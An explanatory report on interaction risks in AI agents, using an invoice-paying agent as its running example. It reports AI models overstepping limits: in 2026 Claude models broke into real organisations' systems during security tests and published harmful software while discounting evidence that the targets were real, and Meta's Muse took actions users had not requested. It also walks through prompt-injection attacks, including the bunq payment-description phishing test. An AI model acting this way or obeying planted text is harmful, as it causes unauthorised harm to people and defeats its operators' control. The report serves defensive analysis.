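# Security risks from the interaction of an AI agent's instructions, model and tools

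## The three parts of an AI agent and how they work together

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model follows written instructions and chooses and uses software tools over several steps to complete a task. The instructions set the task and its limits. The foundation model, a general-purpose language model like those behind ChatGPT, reads the text it is given and chooses the next step. The tools are functions outside the model, such as reading email or sending a payment, and the agent can change things in the world only through them. Much of an agent's security depends on the interfaces, the points where these parts pass text, requests or authority to one another, because faults can arise there even when each part works as designed.

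The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of companies that build the most advanced models, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice that the US standards agency published in January, describes an agent system as one or more generative AI models combined with "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. The notice covers only systems whose actions can leave persistent changes outside themselves. That scope includes an agent that pays an invoice but not a chatbot that only explains one.

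NIST's definition does not list the instructions as a separate part of an agent. That is reasonable for many engineering purposes, since the instructions are just text that the scaffolding passes to the model. But it helps to count them separately when considering security, because somebody with authority over the agent uses them to state what it is for and what it must not do.

### What each part does

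An agent's instructions usually come from more than one person. The developer writes standing rules, the business that operates the agent may add others, and the user types a request. Developers put the standing rules in a system prompt, which *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes as the text that defines the agent's role and constraints. Some developers also train their models to rank these sources, so that the system prompt outweighs a conflicting demand from a stranger. But the ranking is a trained tendency, and a rule such as "never pay more than €500" works only to the extent that the model takes it into account when choosing the next step.

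The model takes in text and produces text. Many models also accept images, but that changes little here. On its own, the model cannot open a mailbox or log in to a bank, and it retains nothing from one call to the next unless something outside it supplies the earlier text again. Its output is also not fully predictable, because a small change in the input's wording can lead to a different choice.

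A tool is usually ordinary software. A payment tool, for example, takes an account number and an amount and sends them to a bank in the same way every time. The model typically sees only a tool description, not the program itself. The description is a short text that gives the tool's name, what it does, when to use it and which values it needs. The model has to guess anything the description leaves out.

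Connecting software links these parts. It collects text for the model, runs the tools that the model requests and carries the results back. NIST's "scaffolding", the Frontier Model Forum's "harness" and Wibowo and Polyzos's "orchestrator" all refer to roughly the same thing. Every action of the agent passes through this software, so it is a natural place to keep records and enforce checks.

### The tool-call cycle

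An agent works by repeating a short cycle. The connecting software first gathers the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far into the context window, which is the text the model reads. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with given values. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window as text. The model then reads the updated context window and again produces an answer or a tool call. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

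Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish agents from older automation by how the steps are determined. A workflow program executes steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, whereas in an agent the model determines the course of action, so nobody specifies in advance that the agent will read the email before the bank statement. This flexibility is the main reason to use an agent, but it also means that the developer cannot inspect the sequence of actions before the agent is in use.

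The model receives the developer's rules, the user's requests and text from outside sources, such as a stranger's email, as one sequence in its context window. The software can label each passage with its origin, but the model has to interpret the labels along with everything else. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in data that the agent will read, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction.

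The window is also finite, so when a long task overfills it, the software has to drop or condense something. This can include safety rules, which tend to come at the beginning. Wibowo and Polyzos describe two remedies. Developers can "pin" the rules so that the software never cuts them, or have it summarise older exchanges, at the risk that the summary omits a subtle constraint.

### One run of an invoice-paying agent

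Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its bills. The developer's standing instructions describe the job and forbid paying any bill twice. The agent has four tools, which read email, read invoices, list the transactions on the firm's bank account and send payments. On 28 November the owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoices under €500. Three invoices have come in: €180 from a stationer, €420 from a cleaning company and €1,150 from a printer leasing company. The owner has already paid the stationer by hand. A correct run could go like this.

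1. The connecting software places the standing instructions, the four tool descriptions and the owner's request in the context window. *Interface: the developer and the owner pass text to the model.*
2. The model emits a tool call to read the email received since 1 November. The software checks that the call has the right form and runs the tool with the firm's mailbox login. *Interface: the model passes a request to the software, and the software passes the firm's authority to the tool.*
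3. The tool returns three messages with invoices attached, and the software adds them to the context window. *Interface: people outside the firm pass text to the model, by way of the tool.*
4. The model calls the invoice reader on each attachment and gets back the payee, the amount, the account number and the due date. *Interface: the tool passes its reading of a document to the model, which would receive a misread digit as readily as a correct one.*
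5. The model calls the transaction list, which shows €180 paid to the stationer on 12 November. *Interface: the bank's records pass to the model as text.*
6. The model emits a tool call to pay €420 to the cleaning company's account. The software forwards it to the bank with the firm's credentials, and the money moves. *Interface: a piece of text becomes an action outside the agent.*
7. The bank's confirmation comes back as text. The model then writes to the owner that it has paid the cleaning company, that the stationer's bill was already settled, and that the printer lease is over the limit. *Interface: the model passes its own account of the run to the owner.*

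The model never accessed the mailbox or the bank directly. The bank received a well-formed order with valid credentials and could not see the owner's request, so the €500 limit existed only as text in the context window. The payment tool would also have sent €1,150 to the leasing company if the model had requested it, because the tool's permissions were broader than the task required.

The model also settled some questions that the owner had left open. "This month's invoices" might mean invoices dated in November or invoices due in November. "Under €500" might apply to each bill or to all of them together. A programmer writing a conventional payment program would have had to choose a meaning for each phrase before the program could run. The model chose while carrying out the task, perhaps without reporting its choices, and it might choose differently in December.

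### Memory and the Model Context Protocol

The model retains nothing by itself, so an agent needs memory to learn the firm's habits. Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish short-term memory, which tracks the current task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions and can hold rules, facts and records of past behaviour. The software saves long-term memory in a database as text, or as data that it turns back into text. It later puts the relevant pieces into the context window, where the model reads them with everything else.

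In the invoice example, the agent might save a note in November giving the cleaning company's account number. In December the software retrieves the note, and the model can fill in the payment without consulting the invoice. But if the number was wrong, the agent will repeat the error every month, and the email the number came from may have been deleted long ago. The Frontier Model Forum warns more generally that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely after the original source is gone. Memory is therefore another interface, between an earlier run of the agent and a later one.

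Agents would have few tools if every developer had to write a separate connection for every mailbox, bank and accounting package. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that addresses this problem. A provider sets up a server that publishes a list of tools, with their descriptions and the values they take. The connecting software fetches the list, shows it to the model, and sends the model's tool calls back to the server in a common format. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, reports that MCP is the main interface through which agents in finance get market data and execute trades.

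MCP standardises how an agent connects to tools, but the firm still has to decide whether to trust those tools. Implementations can let users allow or refuse specific tools for a given task, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that the security of these controls depends on how carefully developers implement them. MCP also makes it normal for an agent to use tools and read tool descriptions that nobody at the firm wrote.

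### Levels of autonomy

An agent that asks before every payment can have the same tools as one that never asks. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for agents in finance. The right-hand column applies these levels to the invoice agent.

| Level | Division of work | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | The agent analyses and recommends; people take every action | Lists the bills due, and the owner pays them |
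| 1, supervised | The agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits; people approve exceptions | Pays bills under €500 and refers the printer lease to the owner |
| 2, delegated | The agent executes a broad range of transactions within a policy; people review periodically | Pays all suppliers within a budget, and the owner checks the statement each month |
| 3, fully autonomous | The agent manages a whole portfolio or operation; people set only goals and constraints | Runs the firm's payments and cash, deciding whom to pay and when |

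The run described above is at Level 1 only if "strict limits" is read loosely, since the phrase suggests something firmer than a sentence in the context window. Mao and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, which they think bring qualitatively new risks. They define an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or means of payment, plans and executes transactions independently, does so without human approval of each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks or exchanges. They call a tool that needs a person to confirm each trade a "co-pilot".

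By the end of 2026, agents that can spend money are consumer products. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the access a user gives them. In the United States, those subscribers also get ChatGPT Wallet, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Meta's agent Muse, launched in September, can also shop and check out. Both companies still require the user to approve purchases. Wallet users approve each one with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). Muse requires a separate approval for every purchase, even with a saved card, according to Meta, as cited in *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026). Agents have gone further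 in trading. Agent OS, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched in August, lets outside agents trade on users' accounts, including in futures. *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* (Chepkova, 2026) reported that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026.

At checkout, Dots and Muse are closer to co-pilots than to autonomous financial agents. This may change, since OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Approval at checkout also does not cover everything an agent can do. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that Muse took actions they had not requested.

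An agent on Binance's platform can operate at Level 2 or 3 if its user chooses. The main boundary is a separate sub-account that the user funds. According to Chepkova, the agent cannot draw on the user's main account or withdraw to outside addresses, but it can trade with whatever the sub-account holds. The exchange receives the agent's orders but cannot see how the model arrived at them. "We really cannot see the reasoning," Jeff Li, Binance's vice president of product, told TechCrunch.

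## What counts as an interaction risk

An interaction risk is a security risk that depends on the combination of an agent's instructions, model and tools, so testing each part alone can miss it. Security risks here include unwanted disclosure, alteration or loss, including unwanted payments, whether or not anyone intended them.

A substitution test can show whether a harm depends on the combination of instructions, model and tools. An evaluator replaces one part with a reasonable alternative, keeps the other two fixed, and checks whether the harm disappears. The evaluator then restores the original part and repeats the test for the others. If only one replacement removes the harm, that part is probably at fault, but if replacing either of two different parts removes it, the harm depends on how those parts work together.

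Because a model's output varies between runs, the comparison has to use rates of harm rather than single runs. Let H(I, M, T) be the share of runs that end in harm with instructions I, model M and tools T, and let I′, M′ and T′ be their replacements. The harm depends on the combination if at least two of H(I′, M, T), H(I, M′, T) and H(I, M, T′) are well below H(I, M, T).

The test depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable alternative. The agent must still be able to do its job, so removing the payment tool to prevent bad payments doesn't qualify. The alternative should also be something a developer might have chosen without knowing about the particular fault. Otherwise, an instruction to divide all amounts by ten would count as a fix for a payment tool that misplaces the decimal point. The test can also give a false negative when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Fixing only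 one doesn't prevent the harm, so the tester has to replace two parts at once.

### The test applied to the invoice agent

In the run described earlier, the agent found the owner's €180 payment to the stationer in the bank records and did not pay again. Suppose the owner had used the firm's credit card instead. The transaction tool lists only transactions from the bank account, as its description states. The model checks the list, finds no payment to the stationer and sends €180, breaking the standing rule against paying a bill twice.

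The developer could prevent this by adding to the instructions that the owner sometimes pays by card and that the agent must ask about any bill with no matching payment. A more cautious model might also notice that the list covers a single account and ask before paying. It would probably do so only some of the time, so double payments would become less frequent but still happen. A transaction tool that included card payments would let the original model follow the original rule correctly.

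Each part would also pass a sensible test of its own. The rule is clear, the model reads the list accurately, and the tool returns every transaction on the account. But the rule covers bills the firm has paid by any means, while the tool reports only payments made one way, and nobody checked that the two matched.

A payment tool that sends €4,200 when the model requests €420 is not an interaction risk. The model's request was already correct, so clearer instructions or a better model would not help. Only replacing the tool removes the harm, and testing the tool alone would reveal the fault.

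### Accidents in which no part fails

Safety engineers knew of this pattern long before language models existed. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) discusses an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of water to the condenser that cooled it. If a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer was required to sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer responded as required. But catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

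Making the components more reliable would not have prevented this, since all of them worked as specified. The design lacked a constraint on how they worked together, requiring water to be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Leveson uses Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for an accident that arises from interactions among components. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that Perrow concentrated on separate failures that combine in unexpected ways, but components that have not failed can also interact unsafely. They also reject Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems. Designers can often loosen the links, as in air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and carefully limits the handovers between them.

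Leveson's account of control fits agents fairly well. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a picture of how the process behaves. In an agent, the instructions supply the goal, the tools supply the means of acting and observing, and the model has to form the picture from its context window. In the credit card example, that picture was wrong because it left out card payments. Leveson describes similar problems among human operators, including those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who received a signal that a valve had moved as commanded when the signal was wired to show only that power had reached the valve.

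Leveson also doubts that accidents have a single root cause. In 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon named Rozo. The approach chart used that letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for another beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations, ranging from crew error to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each fits the facts, so choosing one as "the cause" may reflect the interests of whoever chooses. The substitution test is limited in the same way, because it can identify changes that would have prevented a harm but not who deserves the blame.

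### Why secure parts can form an insecure system

The accidents Leveson describes required an unlucky coincidence, but an attacker can deliberately search for a dangerous combination. SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a summary on a website for security researchers, reports that such attacks have occurred in web browsers, network protocols and other software.

Computer scientists have studied the underlying problem formally since at least the 1980s. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) dealt with noninterference, a strict form of confidentiality. Roughly, a system has this property if the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users can observe. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that the property survives when engineers connect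 systems without feedback. It can fail when there is feedback, but the paper also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) extended the analysis to a family of related properties. These properties generally still hold when two systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next. Only a few still hold when each system's output feeds back into the other.

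A trace is one possible history of a system's inputs and outputs. A checker can find a violation of a rule such as "never send more than €500 in one payment" by examining a single trace. Confidentiality is harder to check because it depends on the whole set of possible traces. An observer learns nothing about a secret only if the same visible output could have occurred with a different secret.

In McLean's example, a system σ₁ can produce every possible history. Its public output reveals nothing about the secret, because any output is compatible with any secret. A second system, σ₂, can produce only the histories in which it copies the secret to the public output, so it reveals everything. Every history in σ₂ is also in σ₁, so removing possible behaviours has destroyed confidentiality. Connecting two systems in a loop also removes possible behaviours, because whatever one sends must match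 what the other receives.

An agent runs in such a loop because each tool result returns to the model and affects its next request. McLean's framework also covers integrity, where the concern is that untrusted input might affect what trusted users receive. A rule that a stranger's email must not influence the firm's payments is of this kind, so it is harder to guarantee than a spending cap. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the invoice agent from working, because an outside invoice has to influence whom the firm pays. The developer therefore has to allow some influence and block the rest.

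These theorems show that evidence about each part may not be enough to establish that the whole system is secure, and that feedback makes the problem worse. They do not imply that every combination of secure parts is insecure. They apply to systems with precise specifications, and a language model does not have one.

### Other kinds of risk and the borderline cases

Some risks are present wherever a model is used. A chatbot can say something false, or a user can get it to give advice its developer has forbidden (a jailbreak). Someone may have implanted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Replacing the model removes all these faults, and a thorough enough test of the model alone could in principle find them.

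The boundary is less clear once the model has tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Suppose the invoice agent's model invents an account number. A more accurate model or a payment tool limited to approved payees could prevent the loss, so the harm depends on both the model and the tool. But a test of the model alone could measure how often it invents numbers, so this is better described as a model fault whose consequences depend on the tools. The same is true of a backdoor that triggers a payment.

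NIST's request for information leaves out weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login systems or memory management. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey includes a conventional flaw only when the language model changes how an attack works or what it can do. Their example is SQL injection, in which a database treats outside text as part of a command. They include it when a language model writes the database command from a request in ordinary language. The flaw may still be a missing check in the database software, but the model gives attackers a new way to reach it.

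In deliberate misuse, the user wants the harmful result. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes, including scams and fraud. An agent that does what a fraudster wants has no mismatch between its instructions, model and tools to repair, and NIST leaves the use of agents for cyberattacks out of its request. A harder case is an employee who gets the firm's agent to pay a false bill. This is misuse because the employee is dishonest. If the employee lacked the authority to make the payment and the agent supplied it, this is also an interaction risk, known as the confused deputy problem.

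Failures among several agents form a separate category, about which NIST asks a separate question. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) mentions impersonation between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. The separate category is useful when the exchange between agents itself produces the harm. For example, a supplier's agent might reissue each unpaid invoice under a new number while the firm's agent treats every new number as a new bill, though each agent could work well with other partners. Other cases with several agents don't need the separate category. If the firm's agent delegates the reading of invoices to a second agent, the second can count as a tool for the substitution test. A misleading email from a supplier's agent is text from outside, like any other email the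 firm receives.

### NIST's three classes

NIST distinguishes three classes of risk that come from using machine learning models in agents. These classes do not correspond exactly to interaction risk.

| NIST's class | What it includes | Relation to interaction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial data | Indirect prompt injection while the agent is working; poisoned data that compromises a model | Injection depends on the combination; poisoning during training produces a faulty model |
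| Backdoored models | Models in which someone has intentionally placed a backdoor | A model fault, though the tools affect its cost |
| Uncompromised models that still cause harm | For example, models that game a specification or pursue misaligned objectives | Often an interaction risk, because the result depends on what the instructions omit and the tools permit |

The mismatch arises because NIST groups risks mainly by whether someone has tampered with the data or the model, while the substitution test groups them by the changes that would prevent the harm. Both are useful, since a security team investigating a suspicious payment needs to know whether an outsider was involved and which parts it could change.

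The double payment to the stationer belongs in NIST's third class, if anywhere, because it involved no tampering. NIST's examples of that class are a model gaming a specification, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, or pursuing its own objective. The model did neither here, but these are only examples, so the class can also include a plain misunderstanding. NIST's request also asks how risks vary with the model's capability, the surrounding software and the use of tools. Answering that would require comparisons much like the substitution test.

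### The 2026 simulation incidents

In 2026 Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, although no outsider had attacked or manipulated the models. Anthropic examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and real organisations' systems installed it.

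The network connection counts as a tool here, because the models used it to act on the outside world. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, since the models could not have reached real systems without a connection. But isolation would not have changed the models' willingness to take such actions. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure probably overstates the usual rate, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct.

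Changing the instructions also had a large effect. The original instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's researchers replayed sections of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context window, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and it never stopped without a reminder. In another incident, the model's assigned target shut down during the exercise. When the researchers replayed that run with explicit permission to abandon an impossible task, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

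Changing the model had more mixed results. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the software, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But at the corresponding point in the incident with the missing target, Opus 5 almost never held back. Replays are also imperfect evidence, because each model had to continue from actions another had already taken.

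Each of the three parts therefore made a difference, and testing them separately could easily have missed the problem. The fault in the four incidents was that the internet connection contradicted the instructions. Internet access can also be intended, as in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model's reading of evidence also depended on context. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

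Anthropic's view of how much the models were at fault changed over the summer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models tended to discount or misread evidence that the internet was real, and that they acted recklessly to complete their tasks. For instance, stronger signs that its target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change the model's actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued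 because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

The September judgement is more convincing, partly because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations. It also fits the UK test, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though its internet access was intentional. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems in Anthropic's incidents. The instructions made the mistake easier by wrongly ruling out internet access and setting no limits on where to search. Neither explains why a model would continue after seeing good evidence that its target was real.

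These incidents are interaction risks, but unlike the chemical plant accident Leveson described, they also involved faulty components. The network did not meet its specification, and the instructions contained a false statement. It is harder to say whether the model met its specification. Engineers could compare the reactor software's behaviour with written requirements, but developers have no comparably exact requirement for how much contrary evidence should make a model doubt its instructions.

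## Data that the model reads as instructions

No outsider interfered with the models in Anthropic's incidents. But an attacker can often misuse an agent without access to its software or its owner's accounts, by writing text that the agent will fetch. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the text can be in an email, a web page or even a payment reference.

The underlying weakness can cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client using Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which was instructed to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, from a colleague called Daniel, was about a team event and asked for a reply to confirm receipt. The model produced a tool call to send the reply. Daniel's request was clearly meant for the mailbox's owner, and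 a human assistant with the same instructions would just have mentioned it in the summary.

### One sequence of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the sequence of tokens so far, predicts a likely next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context window holds a single sequence, and the markers that label the source of each passage are tokens in it too. These markers affect the model's output only because the model learned in training to respond to them.

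Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "pay" therefore has the same embedding whether the owner typed it or a stranger put it in an email, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to act on it.

Other software often keeps instructions and data apart by design. Modern processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as data and will then not run anything stored there. Chatbot developers had a reason not to separate the two, because users want to be able to give instructions anywhere in their input. A user might paste in a letter and ask the model to do what its second paragraph requests.

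The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a blog post in September 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" to mean getting a model to violate its safety policies, which a prompt injection need not do. A request to pay €20 for a software licence violates no safety policy, so a model that is good at refusing dangerous requests might still carry it out, even when it comes from a stranger.

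### The bunq test

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) describes a test on bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The two security researchers wrote it for Blue41, a company that bunq worked with to secure its assistant. Customers can ask the assistant about their money. To answer, the software retrieves the relevant records and places them in the model's context window. Those records include payment descriptions, which the sender of each payment writes.

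The testers transferred €0.02 to the customer's account and put text aimed at the assistant in the description. They didn't need malicious software or access to the customer's phone. When the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the transfer, and displayed a phishing message that looked like a genuine request from the bank to log in again. Fraudsters use phishing messages to obtain login details, usually sending them by email or text from an unfamiliar sender, but this one appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real transactions.

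An attacker would probably not have to wait long for a suitable question. Customers of bunq commonly ask its assistant, Finn, how much they spent on groceries that month, according to the bank's March 2026 press release, *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*.

bunq already had filters in place. These can catch a crude injection with high confidence, but the testers had written their text to blend in with ordinary transaction data. A filter that examined the description alone had little to detect, because the text became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it and used it to write an answer. This makes the fault an interaction risk. A transaction tool that left out the descriptions would have prevented the harm, and a model less inclined to follow them might have done so too. Leaving them out has a cost, however, since a customer may recognise a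 payment only by its description.

Vissers and Van hamme discussed several options with bunq, including passing fewer such fields to the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers and watching for unusual output. They report that they and the bank then confirmed that the fixes worked. This was a controlled demonstration, so it provides no evidence that criminals used the method on bunq's customers.

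This account comes from Blue41, which sells monitoring of AI agents' behaviour and recommends such monitoring in its article. bunq does not seem to have published its own account, and a later version of Blue41's article refers only to "a leading European bank". The basic finding is still easy to believe, because a model that acts on Daniel's innocent request could plausibly act on a well-disguised hostile one. But the article does not report how many attempts the testers needed or which model the assistant used, so it is unclear how often the attack would have worked.

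### Measuring separation

To find out how well models tell instructions from data, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues needed a definition that did not depend on any particular attack. They treat a model as a function g that takes two inputs, a task s and some data d, and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They then add a short extra instruction x, called a probe, to one input or the other. The separation score is

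sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures how much two distributions differ, + joins two pieces of text, and E is the average over many tasks, data and probes. A model that simply ran its two inputs together would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Under this definition, even a model that obeyed only the probes in its data would get a high score, because its behaviour would differ between the two cases. The researchers computed a version that avoids this problem by using probes, each with an answer that would be very unlikely to appear unless the model had followed the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about an unsuccessful product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called ("murder").

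The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, among those it answers when they are in the instructions. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in its instructions, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data, it leaves 60 of the 80 unanswered and scores 75%.

The nine models tested scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 examples, with GPT-4 at only 20.8%. More capable models often did worse than weaker ones from the same family, possibly because the weaker ones struggled to do two things at once. Zverev and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table gives averages for the seven models with public weights. "Utility" means the share of probes that a model answers when they are in its instructions.

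| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompts that explain which text is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved separation but made the models worse at following instructions they were supposed to follow. GPT-4 was an exception to this trade-off, since a better prompt raised both its utility and its separation, which reached 95.3%. It may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help create the examples. Even with the better prompt, it followed hundreds of probes in the data.

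These scores are not attack success rates, because the probes were harmless and nobody had refined them to get past a particular model. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers placed the data in the user's message, where chatbots normally receive requests, which may have made the scores without a remedy look worse than they should. The experiment does show that a model can follow instructions very well and still be poor at recognising whose instructions to follow.

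### Whether training can remove the fault

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, is aimed at security professionals who think they have seen this problem before.

SQL injection is an earlier problem of this kind. It affected many websites that joined a visitor's text to their own database commands. Programmers eventually solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the text separately so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains. Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

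A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. David C's argument, with some of its steps made more explicit, is roughly this:

1. A useful agent has to read text written by outsiders, and this text goes into the same context window as its instructions.
2. The model processes all the text in the same way, by predicting the next token. Labels that identify the source are just more input.
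3. So learned tendencies determine whether the model follows a passage, and no fixed rule prevents it from doing so.
4. Developers train those tendencies on a finite number of examples, whereas an attacker can choose from an unlimited number of wordings and keep trying.
5. Therefore some wording will probably get through, however much training the model has had.

The premise about outside text is true of almost any useful agent, though developers can reduce how much of that text the model sees. The premise about uniform processing is true of standard models, but researchers are trying to change that design. The inference from finite training to a remaining gap is the weakest part of the argument, because a model could in principle learn the right distinction from finitely many examples and apply it perfectly to new ones. Experience so far gives little reason to expect this, but doesn't prove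 it impossible. David C writes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate these attacks, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show that existing techniques must fail.

A small gap in a defence matters more if an attacker can retry cheaply. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At two cents per transfer, as in the bunq test, those attempts would cost €20. Real attempts are not independent, and a bank might notice a thousand strange transfers. But a failure rate that would be excellent for most purposes can still be poor protection against someone who chooses when and how often to attack.

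David C therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary one, but David C thinks that with a language model they should assume some risk will remain and limit the damage. If they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

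### Teaching models whose instructions come first

Model developers mainly reply that models can learn to rank the sources of their instructions. In April 2024, Eric Wallace and five colleagues at OpenAI published a proposal for such an "instruction hierarchy" (Willison, 2024). They pointed out that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless, and that a model would be less useful if it refused them all. They proposed that the model instead check whether an instruction fits with those from more trusted sources.

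Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a precise version of the rule. OpenAI's ranking now puts the system message from the model's provider first, followed by the developer, the user and the results of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source would accept, counting from the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

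The model narrows down its options one source at a time and ignores any source that would leave it with none. Suppose the owner of the invoice agent tells it never to pay more than €500, and a supplier's email demands an immediate payment of €1,150. No response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the demand.

But suppose the email asks the agent to send the supplier a copy of the firm's bank transactions, and nobody has told the agent not to. The agent can then satisfy everyone's instructions at once, so the rule, taken literally, keeps the supplier's request. A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't by itself determine whether a stranger may give any. The developer could add a general ban on following instructions in emails. That would formally cover this case, but the agent would then need to recognise that it should still take into account ordinary lines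 on an invoice, such as a request to quote a reference number with the payment.

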